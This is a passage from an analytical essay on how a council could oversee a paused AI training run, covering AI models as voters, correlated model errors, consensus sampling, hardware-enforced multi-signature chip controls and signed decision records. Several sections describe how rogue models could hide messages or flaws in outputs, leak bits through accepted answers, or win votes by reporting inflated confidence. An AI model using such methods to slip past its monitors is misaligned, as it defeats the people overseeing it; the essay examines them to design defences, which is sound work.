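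Two models can word the same judgement differently, so they need to choose from a short list of answers, such as "brake" or "continue". deVadoss and Artzt also want the models to differ in design, training data, hardware and supplier.

A precedent for using AI models as voters is the Space Shuttle, whose four main computers ran the same flight software in step and could vote out one that disagreed. Voting protected the crew from a broken computer but not from a programming error that all four could share, so a fifth computer ran independently written software as a backup. A flawed AI model is more like a faulty program than a broken computer, which makes the backup the more relevant precedent.

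deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that tolerating even one fault takes four times the computation, that voting causes delay, and that the voting software may have errors of its own. They also accept that models with the same bias could "consistently agree on a bad decision". They report no experiment, so their case rests on the analogy with other fault-tolerant systems.

deVadoss and Artzt give the example of a self-driving car with five modules. Four identify an object on the road as a plastic bag, one mistakes it for a person, and the car drives on. But if the object were a person and only the fifth module recognised this, the same vote would lead the car to hit them. deVadoss and Artzt do warn that a strict threshold can miss a danger that only one specialised module detects.

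Models that read the council's logs should therefore raise objections, and one objection should be enough to send a log to an engineer. If seven models each raise false alarms on 5% of safe logs, independently of one another, at least one will object to about 30% of safe logs. These false alarms give the engineers more to read, but they don't make the run more dangerous.

### An experiment with seven agents

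*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of seven language models can find the right answer even if six are faulty. That is far beyond the one-third limit for Byzantine faults.

The agents answered ten school mathematics problems and ten questions from XSTest, which checks whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests. They then exchanged answers through networks that ranged from a simple chain to a fully connected network, in which every agent could communicate with every other. The first trial paired a stronger model with weaker ones, such as GPT-4o-mini with GPT-3.5-turbo. With six weak agents in the fully connected network, the group got 90% of the mathematics problems and 80% of the XSTest questions right. In a star-shaped network with a weak model at the centre, the XSTest figure was only 10%.

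Zheng and colleagues then added confidence scores between 0 and 1. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The answer with the highest average confidence wins, even if only one agent supports it. They obtained the scores in two ways:

- **Asking the model.** The groups got 90% to 100% of the mathematics problems right, depending on the network, but only 20% to 40% of the XSTest questions.
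- **Reading the model's internal activity.** A small classifier, trained on earlier answers, predicted whether each new one was right. The groups then answered every question correctly in every network, although only one agent in seven had been right at the start.

However, the "malicious" agents were just weaker models trying to answer correctly. The researchers had also chosen questions that strong models tend to get right and weak ones wrong. The experiment therefore tested whether a group can recognise its most capable member. In one worked example, six agents answer 18 with a confidence of 0.005 each, one answers 6 with a confidence of 0.656, and 6 wins. A dishonest agent could win the same way by reporting 0.99, so this rule gives it more power than an equal vote would. The one-third limit still applies to agents that may do anything. Ten right answers out of ten are also compatible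 with a true success rate of about 70%.

### Honest votes for a wrong answer

A committee of models helps only if its members make different mistakes. Decades ago, an experiment by Knight and Leveson showed that separately written versions of a program can fail together. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) summarises similar findings for language models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that polling models on factual questions may be no better than taking a single answer, and can reinforce misconceptions that the models share. Turkmen and colleagues found that correlated errors limit the gains from majority voting, so extra voters soon add little. A study of code-writing models found that their errors cluster, although mixing different models helped.

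These findings make it unsafe to assume that models err independently, but the council would still need to know how often current models make the same mistakes about containment systems. Mistakes about general facts or short programs don't predict this well.

He and Yu examine how shared errors affect a consensus protocol. In their example, several models review a request to let a read-only account make changes to a live computer system. Each model signs once, replies on time and sends everyone the same answer, but all of them overlook that the change breaches a security boundary. The request passes every check in the protocol. He and Yu call such voters an "honest quorum" because they follow the protocol, even though their judgement is wrong.

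No rule based only on signatures and votes can guarantee that a step approved by AI models is safe. For any set of votes the rule would accept, the models could have cast the same votes about a safe step or, by mistake, about an unsafe one. The signatures and votes are the same in both cases, so the rule must accept both. Preventing this error requires something more, such as a program that can check the answer, a trusted verifier, independent evidence, or a measured limit on how often the models are wrong together.

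Adding copies of the same model doesn't help. If one model has enough copies to reach the quorum by itself, the committee will approve an unsafe step whenever all those copies mistakenly vote for it.

An organisation called CSOAI claims to have a working council of 33 AI agents. This claim warrants caution, because the number of agents is little evidence of the council's reliability. A group of 33 can tolerate ten faulty members. If the agents ran on three underlying models, with eleven agents on each, a flaw in one model could make eleven agents faulty, which is more than the council can tolerate.

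He and Yu also extend the usual quorum rules. Suppose that up to *f* of *N* models are hostile. Of the others, up to *e* may wrongly approve the same unsafe step, and up to *u* may fail to approve a safe one. The number of approvals required, *q*, must then meet three conditions:

- *q* > *f* + *e*, so that hostile and mistaken models together cannot approve an unsafe step.
- 2*q* − *N* > *f*, so that two conflicting decisions cannot both pass.
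- *q* ≤ *N* − *f* − *u*, so that a safe step can still pass.

He and Yu illustrate this with seven models, one of them hostile. For seven copies of one model, they assume *e* = 5 and *u* = 2. The first condition then requires seven approvals and the last allows at most four, so no threshold works. For models from three families, they assume *e* = 2 and *u* = 1, and only a threshold of five works. They invented these figures and ran no experiment.

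If two of the seven models may be hostile, as the council assumes of its members, requiring five approvals still works as long as *e* is no more than 2 and *u* is zero. If one other model mistakenly rejected a safe step, it and the two hostile models could block that step. Allowing for two mistaken models in each direction would require eleven models and seven approvals, provided the four extra models didn't raise *e* or *u*.

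The values of *e* and *u* must come from tests with known answers. Even if a committee passed 500 such tests without approving anything unsafe, its true error rate could still be 0.6%. He and Yu suggest results should typically expire after 30 days, or as soon as any of the models changes. The council would find such testing difficult because there are few past training runs for which anyone knows whether the containment was sound.

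*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), from the same research programme, recommends choosing models from different families but warns that even these may have learned from the same sources. A proof that others could check would be better than a vote, but *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) found no system in its survey that attaches one to each AI validator's decision. For some questions, the council can use a direct test whose result doesn't depend on any model's opinion. For example, an engineer can try to reach the internet from inside the training environment.

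### Choosing an answer that several models could have given

Reviewers can't catch every problem by reading a model's output. A model can hide a message in a picture, or a security flaw in a long program, so well that no inspection will find it. The council could face this problem if the developer used AI to write the repaired containment code.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose comparing how likely each model was to produce the output. Their method uses *k* models, of which it assumes at least *s* are safe:

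1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and let it produce a candidate answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the *k* models would have given that answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest of these figures divided by the average of all *k*.
4. If the answer isn't accepted, start again. After *R* failed rounds, give no answer.

Suppose two of three models are safe. If the three models give an answer with probabilities of 2%, 3% and 4%, the method accepts it 83% of the time (the average of the two lowest probabilities, 2.5%, divided by the average of all three, 3%). If a rogue model gives an answer with probability 50% and the other two give it with probability 0.1% each, the method accepts it only 0.6% of the time.

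Kalai and colleagues prove that the method gives an unsafe answer at most *R* times as often as the safest *s* models do on average. In any one round, the chance that a particular answer comes up is the average of all *k* probabilities. Multiplying this by the fraction in step 3 leaves the average of the *s* smallest probabilities, which can't be more than the average for the *s* safest models. Adding this up over all unsafe answers and all *R* rounds gives the limit. Nobody has to know which models are safe or define every kind of unsafe answer in advance. If the safe models produce a hidden flaw once in a million answers and *R* is 10, the risk is at most one in 100,000, whatever the other models do.

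How often the method gives no answer depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap is the sum, over all possible answers, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each answer. It ranges from 0 for models with no answers in common to 1 for identical models. With three models, two of them safe and with an overlap of 0.2, the chance of getting no answer after <em>R</em> rounds is at most 0.9<sup>*R*</sup>. This limit falls from 35% after ten rounds to 4% after thirty, but the extra rounds also triple the limit on risk.

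The main obstacle to using the method is a lack of overlap between models. Small differences in wording multiply over a long text, so two harmless models may have almost no overlap. The need for overlap also conflicts with deVadoss and Artzt's advice to use very different models, which are less likely to share a flaw but also less likely to give the same answer. Kalai and colleagues suggest steering the models towards a common style of answer, for example by having large models give short hints to a small one that writes the text.

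A test of consensus sampling used 30 image prompts and three sources, one of which hid an invented credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time, but consensus sampling never did. It gave no answer for 37% of the prompts when limited to one round, but always gave one within four rounds. However, the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely.

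An accepted answer can still leak up to log<sub>2</sub>(*R* + 1) bits of information. With *R* = 15 this is four bits, so a rogue model would need at least 17 answers to leak the 67-bit card number. The council would have to limit how often anyone used the system.

For a yes-or-no question, an ordinary vote is better than consensus sampling. Suppose each of five sound models has a 1% chance of wrongly approving a run, while two rogue models always approve it. With *s* = 5 and *R* = 5, consensus sampling approves the run 1.6% of the time. A five-of-seven vote approves it only if at least three sound models err, which happens about 0.001% of the time if their errors are independent. If all five misread the log in the same way, neither method helps.

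*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a later version that sometimes returns one of the rejected candidates when the original would give no answer. The council has little need for this, because the run stays paused while engineers write the code themselves.

### An AI that predicts the result

Some proposed systems have a model vote on a person's behalf, which requires information about that person's preferences. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Uniswap and Lido. For each proposal, the system collected the text, the forum discussion, the progress of the vote, market data and the results of similar proposals. GPT-4o-mini then chose the option it judged best for the organisation's long-term growth. Its choice matched the final result 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human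 voter among people who had voted on at least five proposals.

This is a weak test because most votes were hardly contested. In the median vote, the winning side had 99% of the voting power. In the 156 votes where the winner had no more than 60%, the AI matched the result only 54% of the time. On the 118 of these with two main options, it matched 58% of the time, which isn't clearly better than chance.

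The AI could see the running vote count, but this seems to have made little difference, even though a count would normally make the result easy to guess. The AI still matched 91.7% of results when it saw neither the count nor the discussion.

A more serious problem is that agreeing with the result doesn't make a vote good. An AI that matched every DAO's result would have supported the proposals that let attackers take control of Build Finance and Tornado Cash.

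Capponi and colleagues also checked whether the price of a DAO's token rose after its decisions. For most kinds of proposal, it rose after 46% to 52% of the decisions the AI supported and 46% to 48% of those the DAOs adopted. They take this as evidence that the AI's choices made economic sense. But both figures are close to chance, and they were bound to be similar because the AI supported nearly the same decisions as the DAOs.

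A delegate on the council would learn little from such an AI. It would usually predict a 7–0 vote correctly, but in a 4–3 vote, where her choice matters most, it might be wrong about half the time.

### Personal AI stewards

In February 2026 Buterin proposed personal AI "stewards" that would vote on their owners' behalf. They could raise the low turnout in DAOs, where most people don't have time to read every proposal. A steward that reflected its owner's values might also represent her better than a delegate shared by thousands of people.

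One objection is that people could write proposals to influence models instead of human readers. A text that misleads a widely used model could win the vote of every steward built on it, rather than the single vote gained by misleading one person.

A few suppliers could also control many votes. Suppose 600 of 1,000 voters use stewards, and 300 of those stewards run on one company's model. If the other 700 voters oppose a proposal by 400 to 300 but all 300 stewards support it, the proposal passes by 600 to 400. The company wouldn't need to intend this, because an ordinary update could change how all 300 stewards vote. In an AI safety vote, the company might also be the developer whose training run is being judged. The rule against developers voting on their own runs should cover their models too.

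Stewards would also make ballot secrecy harder to protect. A steward needs a detailed record of its owner's opinions to vote as she would. An employer with access to an employee's steward could ask it how she would vote on the containment system, and encrypting her ballot would not prevent that.

Stewards make more sense for thousands of voters than for seven delegates who make a few decisions a month. The delegates have time to read the files and sign their own votes, and they can use several models to look for problems they missed.

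## Could AI chips be made to run only with signatures from several parties?

The council's signed decision cannot by itself stop a developer that ignores it. Several researchers have proposed building chips that would not run, or would not do certain kinds of work, unless enough named parties had signed.

### Buterin's soft pause

Vitalik Buterin described such a system in *d/acc* (January 2025), an essay on technologies that favour defence over attack. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets the hardware keep running only with weekly signatures from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. If any of them withheld its signature, the hardware would stop within about a week. Consumer devices would be exempt.

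He would support this only if he became convinced that legal liability for the harm AI causes was not enough. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people more time to prepare.

The signatures might specify only a period, such as "the week beginning 7 December", and would not name any device, so signatures that kept one data centre running would work in every other. The three bodies could still sign in secret and give the signatures to a favoured government. Buterin mentions an optional safeguard against this, in which the chip would also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, where anyone could copy them. The blockchain would only make the signatures public, and the three bodies would still decide whether to sign.

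Buterin thinks armies would be harder to exempt from this scheme than from a shutdown that relied on law alone. He also expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage governments from extending it to home computers. But he calls it a stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

The council's question concerns a single training run, but the switch works on all devices or none, so refusing to sign would also stop models that hospitals use. A missed weekly signature could also cause a pause by accident. If each body independently failed to sign in one week out of a thousand, the chance of at least one unintended worldwide pause in a year would be about 14%. Signatures that lasted a month would give the bodies time to fix a fault, but a deliberate pause could then take a month to begin.

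### What a flexHEG does

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, could apply narrower rules. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so it can read what goes in and out and block an operation. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a mechanism that wipes the secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

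The guarantee processor could report on the chip's work by issuing a signed receipt for each calculation. A developer could combine these receipts to prove that it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the model. The processor could also enforce rules, for example by refusing to start a very large training run without a licence. Petrie and colleagues note that a remote off switch has to work through licences that expire, because the owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block a shutdown command.

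The developer's chips could block the paused run from continuing until five council members had signed the hash of its plan. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a short program for such k-of-n approval, applied to updates of the processor's firmware (its built-in software). The program computes the update's hash and checks each signature against a list of authorised public keys. It ignores signatures from anyone not on the list, counts each party only once, and accepts the update when *k* parties have signed. The chip needs no internet connection, because the owner can deliver licences and updates by any route.

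A flexHEG can only check what shows up in the computation. If someone uses a model to look for flaws in a computer system, the processor cannot detect whether they mean to repair the flaws or exploit them. It also could not determine for the council whether the repaired containment system is sound.

### Who may change the rules

A flexHEG's rules must be able to change as AI changes, so someone has to control the updates. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) starts with a simple arrangement and then examines alternatives.

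**Unanimous approvers.** A few major states or groups of states act as approvers, and the factory stores their public keys in each device. Every rule change needs all their signatures, so one state can't easily use the rules for its own political ends, because the others can refuse to sign. But the approver least worried about the risk sets the level of caution for everyone, as in the model of Antarctic negotiations described earlier. Adding approvers makes this problem worse, because the most risk-tolerant member of a larger group is likely to tolerate more risk. Adding approvers also slows decisions. Smaller states could share one approver's seat, which would give them a reason to join.

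**Voting.** Under a k-of-n rule, the other parties can outvote a reluctant state. Aarne and Petrie warn that the others could then collude against it, for instance by slowing down a type of chip that mainly that state uses, or by forcing a leading AI power to share its technology. They expect major states to insist on enough votes to block any change, which they put at *n* − *k*. The correct number is *n* − *k* + 1, or three votes on the council. A state unsure whether it will one day be the leader or a leader's victim might still prefer a rule that lets a large majority restrain anyone.

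**Updates that expire.** Each update expires after a set time, such as three months, measured by a clock in the device. If the owner hasn't installed a newer update by then, the device locks, so owners can't keep the old rules indefinitely by skipping updates. The first versions might last only a month so that engineers could correct mistakes quickly. Shorter periods also let the parties tighten the rules sooner, but they give operators more work.

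If updates need unanimous approval and the approvers cannot agree on the next one, the current rules would expire and every device would shut down. Any approver could threaten to withhold approval to win concessions. The threat would be especially strong from a state that had secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips, since a shutdown would hurt only its rivals. Aarne and Petrie therefore let some of the approvers, perhaps a majority or even just one, extend the current rules.

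### A stalled negotiation among three blocs

Suppose blocs A, B and C are the approvers, and the current rules, version 4, expire on 31 March. A and B want version 5, under which chips stop a training run if the model fails a safety test. C thinks the danger is exaggerated and refuses to sign.

If any one bloc can extend the rules, C signs a three-month extension of version 4 on 30 March. Every chip keeps working, and C can extend version 4 again in June and September, so A and B have to offer C something to get the safety test. Even if C then signs version 5, it can secretly extend version 4 as well and keep the old rules running in some of its data centres, because the chips there have no way to detect that version 5 exists.

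If an extension needs signatures from two blocs, C needs A or B to sign, and both refuse unless C accepts version 5. If nobody gives way, all the chips lock when version 4 expires, and the side that can better endure a shutdown gets its way, whether or not it is right about the danger. A and B can also use their own two signatures to extend version 4, install the extension on their chips and withhold it from C. C's chips then stop while theirs keep running, and A and B can demand concessions unrelated to safety.

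Buterin's publication requirement would help in both cases. C could copy a published extension, so A and B could not shut down C's chips without stopping their own. If C had to publish its extension of version 4, the others would see that it was breaking the agreement.

Aarne and Petrie suggest different remedies for secret extensions. Chips could prove remotely which version they are running, although a state might move some of them to a hidden data centre and claim they were lost in transit. Alternatively, each approver's signing key could be kept in a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details of that system to later research.

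For the three blocs, an extension should need two public signatures and allow less than a full update. It could keep existing models running but not allow large new training runs. A stalemate would then delay research, giving C a reason to negotiate, while hospitals would keep their models. Aarne and Petrie consider a similar division, in which the veto applies only to chips for research and development.

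### Fallback rules and ratchets

When a device's rules expire, it could switch to a fallback ruleset that always allows certain harmless uses, instead of locking completely. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, because no later vote could take those uses away. Petrie and colleagues suggest allowing any work on a cluster too small to be dangerous, and workloads that authorities have signed as safe. A tolerable fallback would make extensions less necessary. It might also make majority voting more acceptable to states, though probably not to a major state that would have to give up advanced AI research indefinitely.

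The fallback has to be right the first time, because if owners can always return to it, nobody can force them to repair a loophole in it. A model that authorities signed as safe might also turn out to be dangerous years later.

The founders could also restrict future rules, for example by forbidding any that single out a particular state. A chip would need an exact test for this, rather than wording that lawyers could argue over, and Aarne and Petrie do not know how to write a test that would reliably capture the idea.

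A ratchet, which lets the rules become more permissive but never stricter, is easier to build. Letting owners decide whether to install each update has nearly the same effect, since they will choose the ones that give them more freedom. A ratchet protects owners from abusive new rules but also prevents tighter limits when new evidence of danger appears. It therefore only makes sense if the first rules are very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine that, after a serious incident, states ban all computation above a moderate size on the new chips and then add exceptions for work they have found to be safe.

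### When a state would gain by cheating

Signatures help only while the states that make chips keep to the agreement. Aarne and Petrie model this as a game between two powers. If both comply, each gets a value of 1. If one secretly breaks the agreement, the other abandons it when it finds out, and they race. Winning the race is worth *W*, while losing it and suffering a catastrophe are both worth nothing. If *d* is the chance of a catastrophe and *p* the chance that the first cheat wins otherwise, cheating does not pay as long as

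*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1.

In their example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement (*W* = 1.5) and the chance of catastrophe is 10% (*d* = 10%), so a state should comply unless its chance of winning is above 74%. They think quick detection could keep its chance of winning below that. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the limit falls to 56%, and the chance of catastrophe would have to be one in three to bring the limit back to about 75%.

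The inequality also means that no state gains by cheating, even if it is sure to win, when *d* is above 1 − 1/*W*, which is one third for *W* = 1.5. Aarne and Petrie instead give the limit as 1/*W*, which does not follow from their formula. For *W* = 3, their limit would suggest that a 40% risk of catastrophe deters every state, although a state sure of winning would expect 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 from cheating.

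In this model, rules that chips enforce automatically have a weakness. A state that finds a way around them gets a head start while its rivals' chips are still restricted. If this raised its chance of winning to 90%, cheating would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 1.2, more than complying. An agreement that only checks what chips do lets rivals respond at once, but that also means it could collapse into a sudden race. Aarne and Petrie admit that the model leaves out a lot, including small or ambiguous violations. It also assumes that states dread defeat as much as a catastrophe, which makes cheating look less attractive than it may be.

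### Other ways to build a pause button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares flexHEGs with more limited mechanisms. All of them aim to prevent training runs above a set amount of computation, or to control what happens to the resulting model.

| Mechanism | How it would work | Research time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
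| Hard cap | The chip counts its calculations and stops at a limit | Several years, as for flexHEGs | A developer can split a large run into many small ones |
| Offline licensing | The chip has a budget of calculations and needs a new licence when it runs out | Up to a year, using firmware | Skilled attackers may alter the firmware or forge licences |
| Fixed sets | Chips can exchange data quickly only within a limited group | Less than a year | Newer training methods need far less communication between chips |
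| Model locking | Chips encrypt the trained model, and an outside body decides whether to release the key | One to five years | The developer can still misuse the model internally |

Fixed sets have already become somewhat less promising. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite DeepMind research in which separate groups of chips trained a model to similar performance with about a hundredth of the usual communication. Any limit on computation also becomes outdated as developers learn to do more with less, so an expert panel would have to revise it regularly.

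Offline licensing looks like the best match for the council, which wants to control one known developer in data centres at known addresses. Al Ramiah and colleagues give the licensing power to a central authority, but the chips could instead require five of seven signatures. Inspectors could check for physical tampering, which the firmware does not prevent. The chips accept only firmware signed by their maker, so the maker could still defy the council by issuing a version without the licence check. The council would have to persuade the maker to share control of updates, or check regularly which version the chips were running.

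Model locking could protect the finished model. Each council member could hold a share of the decryption key, using the threshold cryptography described earlier. But the chips must encrypt the model from the start of training, because a developer that has ever held an unprotected copy could run it without the council's key.

Al Ramiah and colleagues do not expect any of these mechanisms to work alone. They also call for a registry of chips, checks on who buys computing power, and laws that limit production and exports.

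### Sixteen years of key ceremonies

Engineers have long built machines that work only when several people take part. Since 2010, the Domain Name System, which turns website names into network addresses, has relied on a master signing key managed by ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names. About four times a year, ICANN staff and volunteers from the internet community meet at one of two secure sites, in Virginia and California, to use the key. Each site has seven volunteers, who hold physical keys to boxes containing smart cards. At least three of them must take part to activate the device that stores the master key. The participants follow a published script, and ICANN streams the ceremony online.

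The system has survived disruptions. In February 2020 a safe would not open and the ceremony took place four days late, but this did no harm because a normal ceremony signs enough material for about three months. When the pandemic stopped volunteers from travelling that April, several sent their keys to ICANN's staff in advance and watched remotely. The group then signed nine months' worth of material in case the next meetings could not be held either. Both problems would have been much more serious if the system had needed new signatures every week and had no reserve.

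ICANN's record is good evidence that a group can keep a shared key safe and available for many years, but much weaker evidence about disputed decisions. ICANN's volunteers confirm that staff have followed a routine procedure, and none of them would gain billions by refusing, whereas the council's members would disagree about whether to sign.

### Ronin and Bybit

The Ronin bridge moved cryptocurrency between Ethereum and a blockchain for an online game. Any five of nine validators could approve a withdrawal. Sky Mavis, the game's developer, ran four of them. In November 2021, during a rush of new users, the game's DAO let Sky Mavis sign on behalf of a fifth. The arrangement ended the next month, but nobody revoked the permission. In March 2022 hackers broke into Sky Mavis's systems, obtained all five signatures and took more than $600 million. The company noticed six days later, after a user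 could not withdraw money.

The hackers needed signatures from five validators, but they could get all five by breaching one company. The council would run the same risk if its civil-society body and safety institute paid one of the states to manage their keys. Each member should run its own signing equipment, and any permission to sign for another member should expire automatically.

In February 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, without stealing the managers' signing keys. They broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, whose website the managers used to prepare transactions, and altered the site. When several managers approved what the site displayed as a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, it sent their signing devices a different transaction, which gave the hackers control of the wallet holding the funds. The FBI blamed North Korean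 hackers for both thefts.

More signatures would have made little difference at Bybit if the extra managers had used the same website. Signing a hash, as suggested earlier for the containment plan, would not be enough either, because a compromised screen can show one plan while the device signs the hash of another. Each council member should calculate the hash from its own copy of the plan, on equipment not supplied by the voting software's vendor. The signing device should then display the hash it is about to sign, so the delegate can compare the two.

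### What exists in late 2026

The chip-security measures closest to wide use in late 2026 are meant to show where chips are, not to make running them depend on permission from several parties. On 30 November Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, said that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI computing power must install its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that the software already covers more than 100,000 processors, but that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for companies that refuse. Nvidia has not given a start date either.

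The software estimates a chip's location partly from how long messages take to travel across a network, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The estimate is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which cites the research centre CSET. That may be enough to show that a chip has left the country, but not that it has moved to a secret data centre across town.

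Some parts of a flexHEG already exist. Petrie and colleagues point to confidential computing, in which a chip encrypts its work and can prove how its owner has configured it. Researchers have used it for a prototype test that hides the model from the examiner and the questions from the developer. Petrie and Aarne add that the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab have been working on software that produces a credible record of how a developer trained a model. Intel sells processors with features that customers can unlock later, which Al Ramiah and colleagues cite as a precedent for licensing. None of these gives a group of states joint control over a chip.

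American law is moving towards tracking too. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism on exported advanced AI chips. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. In March a House committee had voted 42 to 0 for a version that did not force companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), also counts "periodic on-site audits" as a security mechanism and gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that a company can move incriminating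 items off-site before the auditors arrive unless inspections come at random or at very short notice.

The technical obstacles to tracking chips may be smaller than the industry has suggested. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, though he had nothing from them in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Making a chip that resists a government trying to break it open would still be much harder than making one that reports its location.

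Full flexHEGs would take years to spread even after a chip maker committed to them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would replace other chips in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after serious work began. Adding components to existing chips might take two to four years if everything fitted together easily. Their target of large-scale use by 2027 now looks very optimistic.

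### Tampering with the chips

The protection a chip needs depends on what its owner might do. A seal that reveals tampering deters a state that wants to cheat unnoticed, but not one that is ready to break the agreement openly. Rules about future use therefore also need an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. Petrie and Aarne are less sure that anyone can build such an enclosure to withstand an attack by a major state. Even without opening the chip, an attacker can sometimes make it accept unauthorised firmware by disturbing its power supply at the exact moment it checks a signature.

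Someone could also tamper with chips at the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors take apart one in every thousand finished devices. If a state had sabotaged 1,000 devices, the chance of examining at least one would be 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or 63%. But a thief who wants to copy a finished model may need only one compromised device, and the inspectors would have only a 0.1% chance of examining it. Random checks are therefore much better at preventing a large illegal training run than at preventing the theft of a model.

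Rival blocs might not trust a single design, even after inspecting it thoroughly. They could instead place two guarantee processors in each device, one from each bloc, and have the device lock if the two disagreed. Neither bloc could then use a hidden weakness in its own processor without the other processor exposing it. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors and the mechanism that compares their outputs.

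### Chips outside the system

Requiring signatures has no effect on chips built without that requirement, so most existing AI chips would fall outside the system at first. Petrie and colleagues accept that states able to make chips could gradually leave by producing unrestricted ones. Smuggling shows how hard it is to track chips after they are sold. Reports have identified at least eight Chinese networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to the office of a senator quoted in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

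Buterin's target allows for some leakage. If the world had 10 million industrial AI chips and a pause stopped 99% of them, 100,000 would keep running. These would be a limited danger if they were spread among thousands of owners, but in one secret data centre they could support a very large training run, and its owner would have few competitors left. A global pause therefore needs inspectors and intelligence agencies to look for large concentrations of chips. The council's task is easier because it has to watch only one developer.

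### Who could abuse the switch

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that worldwide control over computing would have "significant potential for abuse". Their main safeguard is to require several major states to approve every rule. This protects the approvers from one another but does less for everyone else. For example, three powers could agree on rules that kept smaller countries from developing advanced models, and call those rules safety measures. By contrast, chips that only verify what their owners do would give states no new power to coerce.

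An attacker could also use the system against its owners. Under Buterin's three-of-three rule, disabling one body's signing equipment would be enough to stop the world's industrial AI hardware. Stolen keys could do more lasting damage, because in Petrie and Aarne's design an update can change who approves later updates. Thieves like those at Ronin could use such an update to remove the rightful signers.

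The council should therefore use one set of keys to permit training runs and another, which its members keep offline, to change the rules. Chips should wait at least two weeks before they install an update that changes the list of signers. Any three current members should be able to cancel the update during that time.

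## Does a recorded decision bind a developer, and does the record need a blockchain?

For years, most AI chips will run without the council's signatures, so for now its decision is only an entry in a record. If five members allow the paused run to resume, the entry contains their signatures and hashes of the evaluation report and of the model's weights at the time of the pause. A court examining the entry a year later could establish only some facts from it.

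### What an entry can prove

The signatures show which members' keys approved the text. The report's hash identifies the version they approved. If a developer later produced a milder report, its hash would be different. The entry's position in the record shows whether the approval came before or after another decision, such as a revocation.

The exact date is harder to prove because it comes from the members' own clocks. The council can show that the entry was written no earlier than a given morning by including something nobody could have predicted, such as that morning's newest hash from a public blockchain. Publishing the entry's own hash the same day shows that it existed by then.

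None of this shows that the report was true. Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018) warn in *Blockchain Technology Overview* that users can submit false data that looks as if it came from a valid source, and that such data is hard to check automatically.

The entry also can't show that the developer is running the approved model. If the council asks for the running model's hash, the developer can compute it from a stored copy of the approved model while running a different one. Even when the developer is honest, the hash can't distinguish a trivial update from a dangerous one, because the slightest further training changes it completely.

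### Documents, logs and blockchains

The simplest record is a document with five signatures and a copy for each member. Nobody can alter it without invalidating the signatures, but it doesn't show whether a later document replaced it. A developer could show inspectors a permission signed in March without disclosing that it was revoked in April.

A transparency log solves this problem. It is an append-only public record, and if its operator alters or hides entries, the tampering can be detected. The largest working example is Certificate Transparency, which covers the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued such certificates, created hundreds of false ones, and somebody used a false Google certificate to spy on people in Iran. Google engineers then designed public logs of certificates. Chrome and Safari now reject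 a certificate unless several logs have promised to record it, so website owners can search the logs for certificates they never ordered.

The log's operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. In a log of eight entries, the operator can prove that entry 3 is included by supplying three hashes: one for entry 4, one for the pair 1–2 and one for the group 5–8. Anyone can combine these with entry 3 and check that they produce the root. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order.

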